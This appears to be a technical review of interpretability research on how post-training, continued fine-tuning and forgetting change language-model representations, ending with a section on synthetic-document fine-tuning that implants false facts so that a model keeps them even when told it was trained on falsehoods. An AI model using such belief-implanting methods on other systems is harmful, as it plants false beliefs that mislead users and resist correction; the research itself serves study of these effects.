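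The result of a patch can depend on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two components that feed a third. If the new answer requires the new version of both components (an AND gate), inserting one of them into the old model does nothing, but inserting the old version of either into the new model removes the answer. If the new version of either component is enough (an OR gate), inserting one into the old model produces the new answer, but inserting one old component into the new model does nothing. Comparing old and new models therefore also requires patching in both directions.

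They also warn that a patched activation already reflects the computation in the layers below it. If a patch at layer 16 transfers the new answer, the difference has reached that position by layer 16, but it may have arisen much earlier and at another position. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes patching activations, which finds where information becomes effective, from intervening on the weights, which is needed to find the weights responsible.

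A language model stores keys and values for every earlier token at every layer (the KV cache), and attention reads them when the model writes its answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks and swapped caches between the base and tuned versions, exchanging more than one layer at a time. With the tuned model's cache, the base model mostly adopted habits such as always replying in German. Skills such as extracting records into JSON mostly did not transfer, so they depended on the tuned weights while the model was writing.

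Much of the transferable effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at such positions, and that the base model's own layers can then use it. They used LoRA, and the tuned models relied less on their caches when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

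### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock combined stitching and patching with probes to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns those representations into answers. The study covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. The main task was to say whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries.

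Laubrock scored each text by the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of naming the options. He then computed the AUC of these scores, counting AI texts as positive, and converted it to d′. A negative d′ means that the scores tended to lean more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts every score by the same amount.

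| Texts | Probes (median d′) | Classifier on word frequencies | Answers of base models (d′) | Answers of post-trained models (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | d′ 1.73 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | AUC at least 0.99 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | AUC at least 0.99 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the classes well, but the model's answers were mostly near chance and often reversed. In 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same word for more than 95% of the texts, so d′ here describes how the model ranked the texts and is a poor guide to how many it classified correctly.

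With identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the decline was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations. For models with a checkpoint released after each training stage, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, d′ fell during that stage from 0.43 to −0.04 for Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 for OLMo 2.

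The errors came partly from a wrong idea of what AI text looks like. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt usually improved the answers, but they helped both base and post-trained models, so they did not close the gap between them.

Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. When the prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Some of this difference arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

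It is doubtful whether any of these models represents *authorship*. On the chats, the word-frequency classifier did at least as well as the probes, and so did a probe on the average of the input word vectors (1.48), which the network had not yet processed. A probe fitted on newspaper segments also ranked the chats backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in Gemma 3, so the probes had picked up stylistic cues that mark AI text in one genre and human text in another. Laubrock acknowledges that a model with one fixed policy for all texts would then do well on some genres and below chance on others. A model could therefore show this pattern without misreading a single internal signal of authorship.

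### Locating the decline

Stitching together layers from the base and fine-tuned models traced the decline to surprisingly early layers. A hybrid with the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 0.59 on the textbook summaries, at least as well as the base model, which scored 0.43. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers fine-tuned and the rest from the base model, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, using the fine-tuned model's first 6 layers was enough to produce the whole decline.

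The hybrid's score of −0.50 is a reason for caution, because the fine-tuned checkpoint scored only −0.04. The hybrid overshot that checkpoint by 0.46, which is almost exactly the difference between the parents that the experiment was meant to locate in the network. On these texts, ten of the 36 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their parents.

As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested the hybrids on a judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed, whether assorted factual statements were true. Only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range. But the models were well above chance on those statements, whereas a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts when performance is near chance. The proper control would be a judgment near chance that fine-tuning had left alone, and nobody has run it. The stitching results are therefore good evidence that the lower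 layers matter, but they give little indication of how much.

Patching at layer 16 gave clearer results. Swapping the text's activations between the base and fine-tuned Apertus models changed almost nothing. The base model stayed at 0.43, and the fine-tuned one went from −0.04 to −0.11. Swapping the activations at the later positions, which hold the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference in both directions. The fine-tuned model rose to 0.41 and the base model fell to −0.42. OLMo 2 behaved the same way.

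By layer 16, however, attention has already carried information from the recipient's own version of the text to later positions many times, so patching the text at that layer may be too late to have an effect. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, the text activations transferred none of the difference at any of them. In Apertus, they transferred 22% to 46% of the difference when patched into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 on. Activations for the instruction before the text transferred part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

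The results from frozen probes were broadly consistent with this. At the text positions, d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, while at the last position of the prompt it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. But the probes at the text positions were already at the highest measurable d′ in 89% of the tests on textbook summaries and 67% of those on newspaper segments, so a modest loss would not have been visible in those tests. And since word frequencies are enough for this task, stable probe performance may show only that fine-tuned models still encode which words a text contains, which we would expect of any working language model.

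### Negated statements

To give a case that others can reproduce, Laubrock used public sets of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Post-training helped on these statements. At the highest measurable d′, 4.54, practically every pair of a true and a false statement is in the right order.

| Model | Answer, base | Answer after supervised fine-tuning | Answer, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
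|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

Word counts don't explain these probes' results as easily, because the true and false versions differ only in the country they name. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the information needed to answer correctly was present at the last position, where Laubrock fitted the probes, but the models still answered badly. On assorted factual statements without negation, the base models' answers already scored close to the probes (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), and fine-tuning changed little.

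Supervised fine-tuning did change the geometry at the last position, even though a probe fitted on negated statements had a perfect score throughout. Laubrock also fitted probes on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, these probes ranked the negated statements backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. Their direction apparently tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05.

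Stitching placed the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In Apertus, 12 fine-tuned layers under the base model's upper layers were enough for a perfect score. To find where in the prompt it happened, Laubrock patched fine-tuned activations into the base model layer by layer. In OLMo 2, they transferred these shares of the repair:

| Patched after layer | Positions of the statement | Positions after the statement |
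|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 with those from the fine-tuned model gave the base model most of the fine-tuned model's ability, even with the layers above unchanged. By layer 16, the difference had moved to the positions after the statement. The question came before the statement in this prompt, so it could have influenced the statement's activations. But when Laubrock put the statement first, its activations at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the improvement.

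In the other three models, the statement's activations transferred less of the repair, at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. From about the middle of the network on, activations at the positions after the statement transferred the repair in all four models. In Gemma 3 12B, activations at the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of it a third of the way through the network.

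The small share in Gemma 3 4B is misleading by itself. When Laubrock reversed the patch, putting the base model's activations for the statement into the post-trained model, d′ fell from 3.42 to 0.09. This matches the pattern Heimersheim and Nanda describe for an AND gate, in that the repair seems to need both a new representation of the statement and new processing after it. For Apertus and Gemma 3 12B, the reverse test is not very informative because their post-trained versions were at the maximum d′, where a small disruption would not have shown. The results for both Gemma 3 models are also less secure because the base versions put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words.

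### How much of this is a change of readout?

Laubrock concludes that post-training changed how the models read out what they represent. That conclusion depends on where we divide the representation from the readout. If we divide the network at layer 16, as we would in the scheme *f* and *g*, nearly all of the repair happens below that layer. The base model's upper half could already turn the new activations into correct answers, so at that layer the representation changed and the readout was fine. Laubrock in effect divides by position, treating what the model holds at the tokens of the text as the representation and everything that happens at later positions, in every layer, as the readout.

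Under that definition, the authorship results in OLMo 2 fit a pure readout account. The text activations transferred nothing at any layer, and frozen probes on them kept most of their accuracy. The Apertus results fit the account only from layer 14 up. The results for negated statements in OLMo 2 contradict it, because fine-tuning changed the model's representation at the statement itself, and the old readout still worked well on the changed representation. Laubrock makes the same point and counts the study as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

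The patches also do not show where the later positions got their new content. Patching the positions after the statement at layer 16 carries over whatever they had gathered from the statement at lower layers. Exchanging the statement's activations at all lower layers at once, much as Loos and Eberle exchanged whole caches, would help to show whether the new content came from the statement or arose at the later positions, but Laubrock did not do this.

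The evidence on location comes from two models for authorship and four for negation. Another task, telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, gave no clear answer. Probes could tell the reviews apart with a d′ of at least 2.5, but the d′ of the models' answers never rose above 0.86, and patching pointed to the question positions in only two of four tests.

### Changing the training data

The fine-tuning data may explain why fine-tuning repaired one judgment and damaged another. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of the data for Apertus gave a similar result. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, in most versions adding about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The texts were always the same,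 but the labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype (the more formal half of the texts counted as "AI"), or the question was an unrelated one about the topic. The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
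| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the answers excellent on news and good on textbook summaries, which other AI systems had written, but worse than chance on the chats. The stereotype helped somewhat on the textbook summaries, the only test texts in which the AI versions were more formal.

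At the text positions, probes fitted on one model and applied to the other, between the base and fine-tuned models, lost at most 0.02 in d′, except for one loss of 0.15. On the chats, a probe refitted at the last position scored 1.32 in the model trained with correct labels, compared with 1.42 in the base model. The cues were therefore still readable after training, even though the model's answers had become worse than guessing.

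At the last position, the d′ of frozen probes on the newspaper segments fell by 2.09 after training with correct labels. It also fell by 0.86 after training with random labels, even though that training hardly changed the answers to those texts. The size of the shift in geometry is evidently a poor predictor of how much the answers change.

Laubrock then tested whether the model answered wrongly on the chats because it was applying what it had learned about news. Laubrock fitted a probe on news in the base model, before any of this training, and used it to score each chat message. After training with correct labels, the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with these scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. A classifier trained on the same news using only word frequencies predicted the answers less well (0.32), and controlling for its score left the probe's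 correlation at 0.63. The training seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already had, and those features indicate the wrong answer on chats.

This is the best evidence in the study for a changed readout, because Laubrock controlled the cause and predicted the error for each text. But it covers only one base model, trained with LoRA, and the evidence that the text representation stayed the same comes from probes whose scores were near their maximum on two of the three sets of texts. It also doesn't explain why OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, on about 940,000 conversations, lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The 20,000 conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, so it is still unknown which part of the official fine-tuning data caused the decline.

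## What happens to a representation when training continues for a long time?

The result of comparing two checkpoints can depend on how much training separates them. Researchers who followed models through many checkpoints found that concepts mostly become linearly decodable early in pretraining. When later training removes a concept from a model's answers, the concept usually stays decodable for some time and may fade only after much more training.

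### How concepts become decodable

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* covers 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The researchers tracked twelve concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and how common a word is. They used selectivity to measure decodability, and also measured how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to the directions the probe had found.

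To do this, they computed the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to each activation, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the loss fastest. A probe uses only *k* of the activation's *d* dimensions. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those dimensions, the share of the gradients' squared length that lies within them is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^{\top} g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}.$$

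A random set of *k* dimensions would capture *k*/*d* on average, so the researchers express the share relative to that and subtract the same quantity for a probe fitted to the control task. They call the result concept energy:

$$\text{CE} = \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d} - \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}.$$

For example, 15 dimensions out of 1,000 would capture 1.5% by chance. If the real probe's dimensions capture 6% and the control probe's capture 3%, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the concept energy is 1.

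The first clear peak in concept energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. For the seven grammatical and semantic concepts, energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, in the first 1% of training. But nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and choosing the earliest makes energy more likely to come first. When timed by its highest peak instead, energy came first for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. When timed by the step at which half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 in each model, so the evidence for this order is suggestive at best.

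For subject-verb agreement, the case the researchers could test most directly, behaviour changed later than decodability. In the smaller model, selectivity rose fastest around step 300, and accuracy on a test of grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,400. Some of the early rise in selectivity may come from a shortcut, since a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was already right 85% of the time. The smaller model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but word frequency stayed decodable, so even in pretraining a property can remain decodable after the model's predictions have stopped following it.

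### Drift during the rest of pretraining

Probe accuracy for Python constructs was near its ceiling from OpenCoder-1.5B's first saved checkpoint onwards, so it can't show what changed after that. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) instead followed the neurons that respond to each of 169 constructs, up to 2 trillion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, Wilam listed the 5% of the model's MLP neurons that responded most strongly to each construct.

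For 16 of the constructs, the grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The model's loss on those tokens stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the lists of neurons kept changing. Only 14% of the neurons listed at that point were still on the lists at the end of training. Removing the neurons on the final lists from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. Removing those on the earlier lists from the same model raised it by only 0.14 nats more, a difference Wilam could not distinguish from zero.

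Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the neurons that carry a piece of information change while behaviour stays the same. In OpenCoder, 57% of neurons that left a list later rejoined it, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were off the list at the same moment, so each list seems to be a changing sample from a larger pool. The geometry kept changing while the information stayed linearly decodable.

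The training data contained these constructs throughout, so training would have corrected any drift that worsened the model's predictions about them. Training would not correct drift in the representation of a concept that is no longer needed to predict the data.

### Forgetting in the output and in the representation

When a network learns several tasks in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones often collapses, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed measuring how much of this reflects a worse representation. They fit the best linear probe for the old task before the new training and another one after it:

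$$\text{representation forgetting} = \text{Acc}(p_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{before}}) - \text{Acc}(p_{\text{after}}, h_{\text{after}}).$$

In one test, an image network learned to classify five kinds of picture and then five others. Its accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a refitted probe fell by only 5.7 points. In a longer test with ten tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a refitted probe reached 64.8%.

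In these experiments each task has its own output layer, and training on later tasks doesn't change the old task's readout. The old output layer is in effect a frozen probe, and it fails because the activations it reads have changed.

A refitted probe can also overstate how much a network remembers, because the probe may use features that the network learned from later tasks. In a version of the ten-task experiment where the network learned little from each task, its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after training on it. Nine tasks later, a probe reached 39.8% on the first task, which memory of that task alone can hardly explain.

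In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call a drop in the accuracy of the network's own answers shallow forgetting and a drop in a refitted probe's accuracy deep forgetting. Mixing a small number of old examples into the new training data prevented deep forgetting in image networks, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more old examples. Networks that began from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting.

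Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a language model's knowledge could survive a sudden collapse in performance. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as when someone was born. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

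At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. At the end of the second task, the retrained model still answered 96% correctly. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights. The experiment didn't use probes, and it doesn't show that the activations stayed the same. The loss of accuracy seems to come largely from changes in the lower layers, because freezing those layers during the second task raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. If we treat the output of those layers as the representation, then this part of the loss comes from a change in the representation.

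### Deleting half of a grammar

In these studies, the old answers disappeared quickly while much of the information remained. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued fine-tuning until the representation failed too, and worked out what determines when each loss happens.

The experiments used an artificial grammar in which the correct representation is known exactly. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which act like synonyms. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so a sequence always determines the symbols that produced it.

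Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the remaining grammar for up to ten million steps. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model generate sequences, identified the rules it had used, and calculated what share of them were deleted rules. This share started at one half.

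To measure the representation, they took a sequence *x* from the reduced grammar and made a second version, *Rx*, by expanding one symbol with a deleted rule instead of a kept one. The symbol itself stayed the same, so a model that still understands the deleted rule should represent the two versions alike. They recorded the activations after the final normalisation at the second-to-last token, standardised each coordinate, and computed the overlap

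$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right].$$

An overlap *q* near 1 means that the model treats the two rules as equivalent. The baseline is the overlap measured when the symbol is replaced with a different one. If *q* falls to this baseline, the model distinguishes a deleted rule from its former synonyms as sharply as it distinguishes two different symbols.

During fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the output fell quickly from one half to nearly zero at every level. The overlap stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude longer before falling. The researchers also refitted a linear probe at each checkpoint on sequences with kept rules only, and it could identify the symbols behind deleted rules until this late decline.

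The model also continued to use what it represented. When deleted rules appeared only in the earlier part of a sequence and the last token followed from kept rules, the model's prediction of that token stayed near the best possible until *q* started to fall. But when given the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, the fine-tuned model nearly always completed it with kept rules, even if that half used deleted ones.

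The overlap compares two inputs at the same checkpoint, so it can miss changes between checkpoints. It would stay at 1 if training moved both activations in the same way. The experiment shows that the model continued to treat the rules as equivalent, but the geometry could still have changed a lot, and a frozen probe could still fail.

### Why the two losses take different times

Luo and colleagues attribute the first loss to the average gradient. Before fine-tuning, a token has about six possible successors within its pair. Afterwards it has three, so the probability of each kept successor must rise from 1/6 to 1/3 and that of each deleted one must fall to zero. Every batch pushes the weights in the same direction until the output matches these probabilities. Rules at higher levels affect individual tokens less because many lower-level choices come in between. Luo and colleagues calculate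 that this weakens the signal by a factor of about √3 per level when three rules remain. The higher-level rules took correspondingly longer to disappear.

The second loss seems to come from noise. Once the output fits the new data, gradients from different batches don't consistently preserve or damage the unused representations. But each update still moves the weights slightly, and over many steps these random movements add up.

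The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however small the gradient is. If all steps go in the same direction, a weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is only η√*t*. To move a distance *D* therefore takes

$$t_{\text{gradient}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}.$$

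Halving the learning rate doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Suppose that at some learning rate the behaviour disappears after 1,000 steps and the representation starts to fade after a million:

| Learning rate | Behaviour gone | Representation fading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1,000 |
| η/2 | 2,000 steps | 4 million steps | 2,000 |
| η/10 | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps | 10,000 |

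A lower learning rate makes the representation last longer after the behaviour is gone, even relative to the time training takes to change the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The curves for the model's output coincided when plotted against *t*η, and those for *q* when plotted against *t*η². They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but *q* declined on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression of the rules therefore can't be what erased their representations.

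The account of the second loss is better supported than that of the first. The calculation for the first loss assumes that fine-tuning only adjusts a linear readout of fixed features. But when the researchers trained a linear approximation of the transformer around its pretrained weights, it matched the real model only for the lowest-level rules and was slower for the others. Some change in the features evidently helped to suppress the higher-level rules during the first phase, even though *q* stayed near 1.

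Relearning speed was an imperfect guide to what remained. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, and this increase began while probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. Between the two losses, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than an untrained model learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly than an untrained model did, because it first had to undo the suppression. These relearning times come from a single run.

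### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

The noise account predicts that anything that controls how far the weights move should also control how long the representation lasts. Luo and colleagues compared two additions to each update, both with strength λ:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta).$$

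Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all weights toward zero. Another technique pulls the weights θ back toward their pretrained values θ₀. Both act over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

Neither weight decay nor a pull toward the old weights changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output, because the rules were gone long before either could have much effect. Strong enough weight decay removed the representations after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, before the noise could erase them. When the pull toward the old weights was strong enough, the representations lasted the whole run. If weight decay determines how long a representation lasts, halving the learning rate should only double that time.

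Lanzillotta and colleagues had derived the same factor in a different way. They prove that the average activation for an old class shrinks in proportion to (1 − ηλ)^*t* when a network has fully fitted its new classes and no longer sees the old ones. This result depends on several assumptions about how such networks arrange their classes. The old classes can also remain separable, because their spread can shrink too.

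### From a grammar to English and French

To test the result on ordinary language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, and it stopped producing French well before step 100.

Researchers compared the model's activations for a French sentence with those for the same words in scrambled order. If the two become alike, the model no longer represents what makes the sentence coherent. Their similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps, around the time French context stopped helping the model predict text. When the researchers retrained the model on both French and English from step 100, it recovered French almost at once. From step 1,000 onwards, recovery took nearly as long as for a model trained only on English. Results were similar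 for English and Turkish, which differ much more in grammar.

The gap was much smaller here than in the artificial grammar, and the second loss came early. A hundred steps was about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining. Weight decay was not the main cause, since the pattern was similar without it. It is less clear whether accumulated noise was the cause, because Luo and colleagues report the learning-rate comparison only for the grammar. They also fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and found a similar separation only in some cases.

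### What this implies for large models

Luo and colleagues suggest that large models are in the period between the two losses if people can still bring out their suppressed abilities. This would fit Laubrock's finding that probes on the text of a prompt mostly kept working after post-training. But none of these studies measured when the second loss begins in a large post-trained model, and there are reasons to doubt that the times from the small models apply to large ones.

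Weights in larger models may not drift freely. In the single layer of OpenCoder-1.5B that Wilam measured, the weights moved less than they would have through independent random steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they covered 65% of the distance expected from such steps early in pretraining and 30% late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. Wilam could not determine what confined the weights. However, the model was still training on its full range of data, which may have confined them. If so, narrow fine-tuning would confine them less.

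Repeated fine-tuning can also move activations a long way. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in turn with LoRA and measured how far its activations on general mathematics problems had moved. By the end, the typical change was 64% of the original activations' size when each task had a new LoRA correction, and 97% when all tasks shared one. Seven equal changes would add up to seven times a single change if they all pointed the same way, and to √7, or about 2.6, times if they were perpendicular to each other. The actual totals were smaller than in the perpendicular case, so the changes partly cancelled, but the totals were still growing after the seventh task. Wu didn't measure decodability, so these distances can't show whether any concept was lost.

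The kind of fine-tuning matters too. Luo and colleagues only removed rules in their main experiments. In another experiment, they replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The model's predictions soon got worse, and it had to relearn that level and the levels above it. Their measure for this experiment used the new grammar, so it doesn't show how long representations of the old rules lasted. Training that contradicts what a model has learned could damage representations sooner than training that leaves some of it out.

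A probe fitted soon after fine-tuning will often find the concept still decodable, even if more of the same training would eventually erase it. The result describes only that checkpoint. It doesn't show that the training method leaves representations alone, or that the change is a permanent wrapper around them. The number of steps is also a poor basis for comparing studies. If noise erodes the representation, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 do as much damage as a million steps at 0.00001.

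A frozen probe can fail much earlier than a refitted one, as Dingeto's did, because a concept's representation can move long before it fades. If a refitted probe fails after very long training, the new data did not necessarily oppose the concept. Noise from equally long training on any other data that didn't use the concept might have had the same effect.

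## Can training install a new fact, and is it represented like an old one?

The experiments described so far followed concepts that a model already had. Researchers can also train a model to treat a specific false claim as true, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Because they know what the training was meant to add, they can compare the new claim with facts the model learned in pretraining. If the model has only learned to repeat the new claim, its activations might still represent the claim as false.

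### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

The usual method is synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated texts written as if a false fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adapts a pipeline that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier that year. The pipeline starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. This detail is needed because a bare claim, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, leaves too much open, including whether a year would still be as long. A language model then proposes kinds of documents that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, writes documents of those kinds, and revises each once.

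For each fact, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, to predict this text as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a short marker, which they excluded from the training loss so that the model would not learn to produce it. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the implanted fact when answering questions only loosely related to it.

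Installing the falsehood usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the falsehood elsewhere. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. They measure it by three criteria:

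- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in related tasks that don't mention it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact when it reconsiders its answer or when someone argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** the activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements.

They drew partly on philosophical work, including *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* by Herrmann and Levinstein, which proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, and coherent, so that it does not represent both a claim and its negation as true. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. An implanted falsehood is inaccurate by design, so the accuracy condition has to apply to the model's beliefs as a whole. The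 other three conditions help in judging what each probe test can establish.

The 24 false facts in the main experiments came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
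| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its pretraining data end. A false claim about an event before the cutoff may contradict something in the training data, while a claim about a later event does not.

### Documents, prompts and direct edits

Slocum and colleagues compared training on synthetic documents with two methods that need less computation. For prompting, they had another language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. To edit the weights directly, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that stores a fact and changes an MLP there so that the activation for the subject ("the optimal temperature for baking cakes") leads to a new object ("450°F"). AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that barely affect how the model processes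 other text. Since it handles only short statements, the researchers split the description of each fact into single-sentence claims.

The tests of generality included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents mostly applied the false fact, although neither did so reliably in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

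False facts held up better under challenge when models were trained on documents than when they were prompted. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The prompted models often returned to the truth, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to the falsehood. The trained models also kept to it through four rounds of debate with another language model, except on some of the egregious facts. Letting a separate reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer before it answered (up to about 1,200 tokens) made almost no difference.

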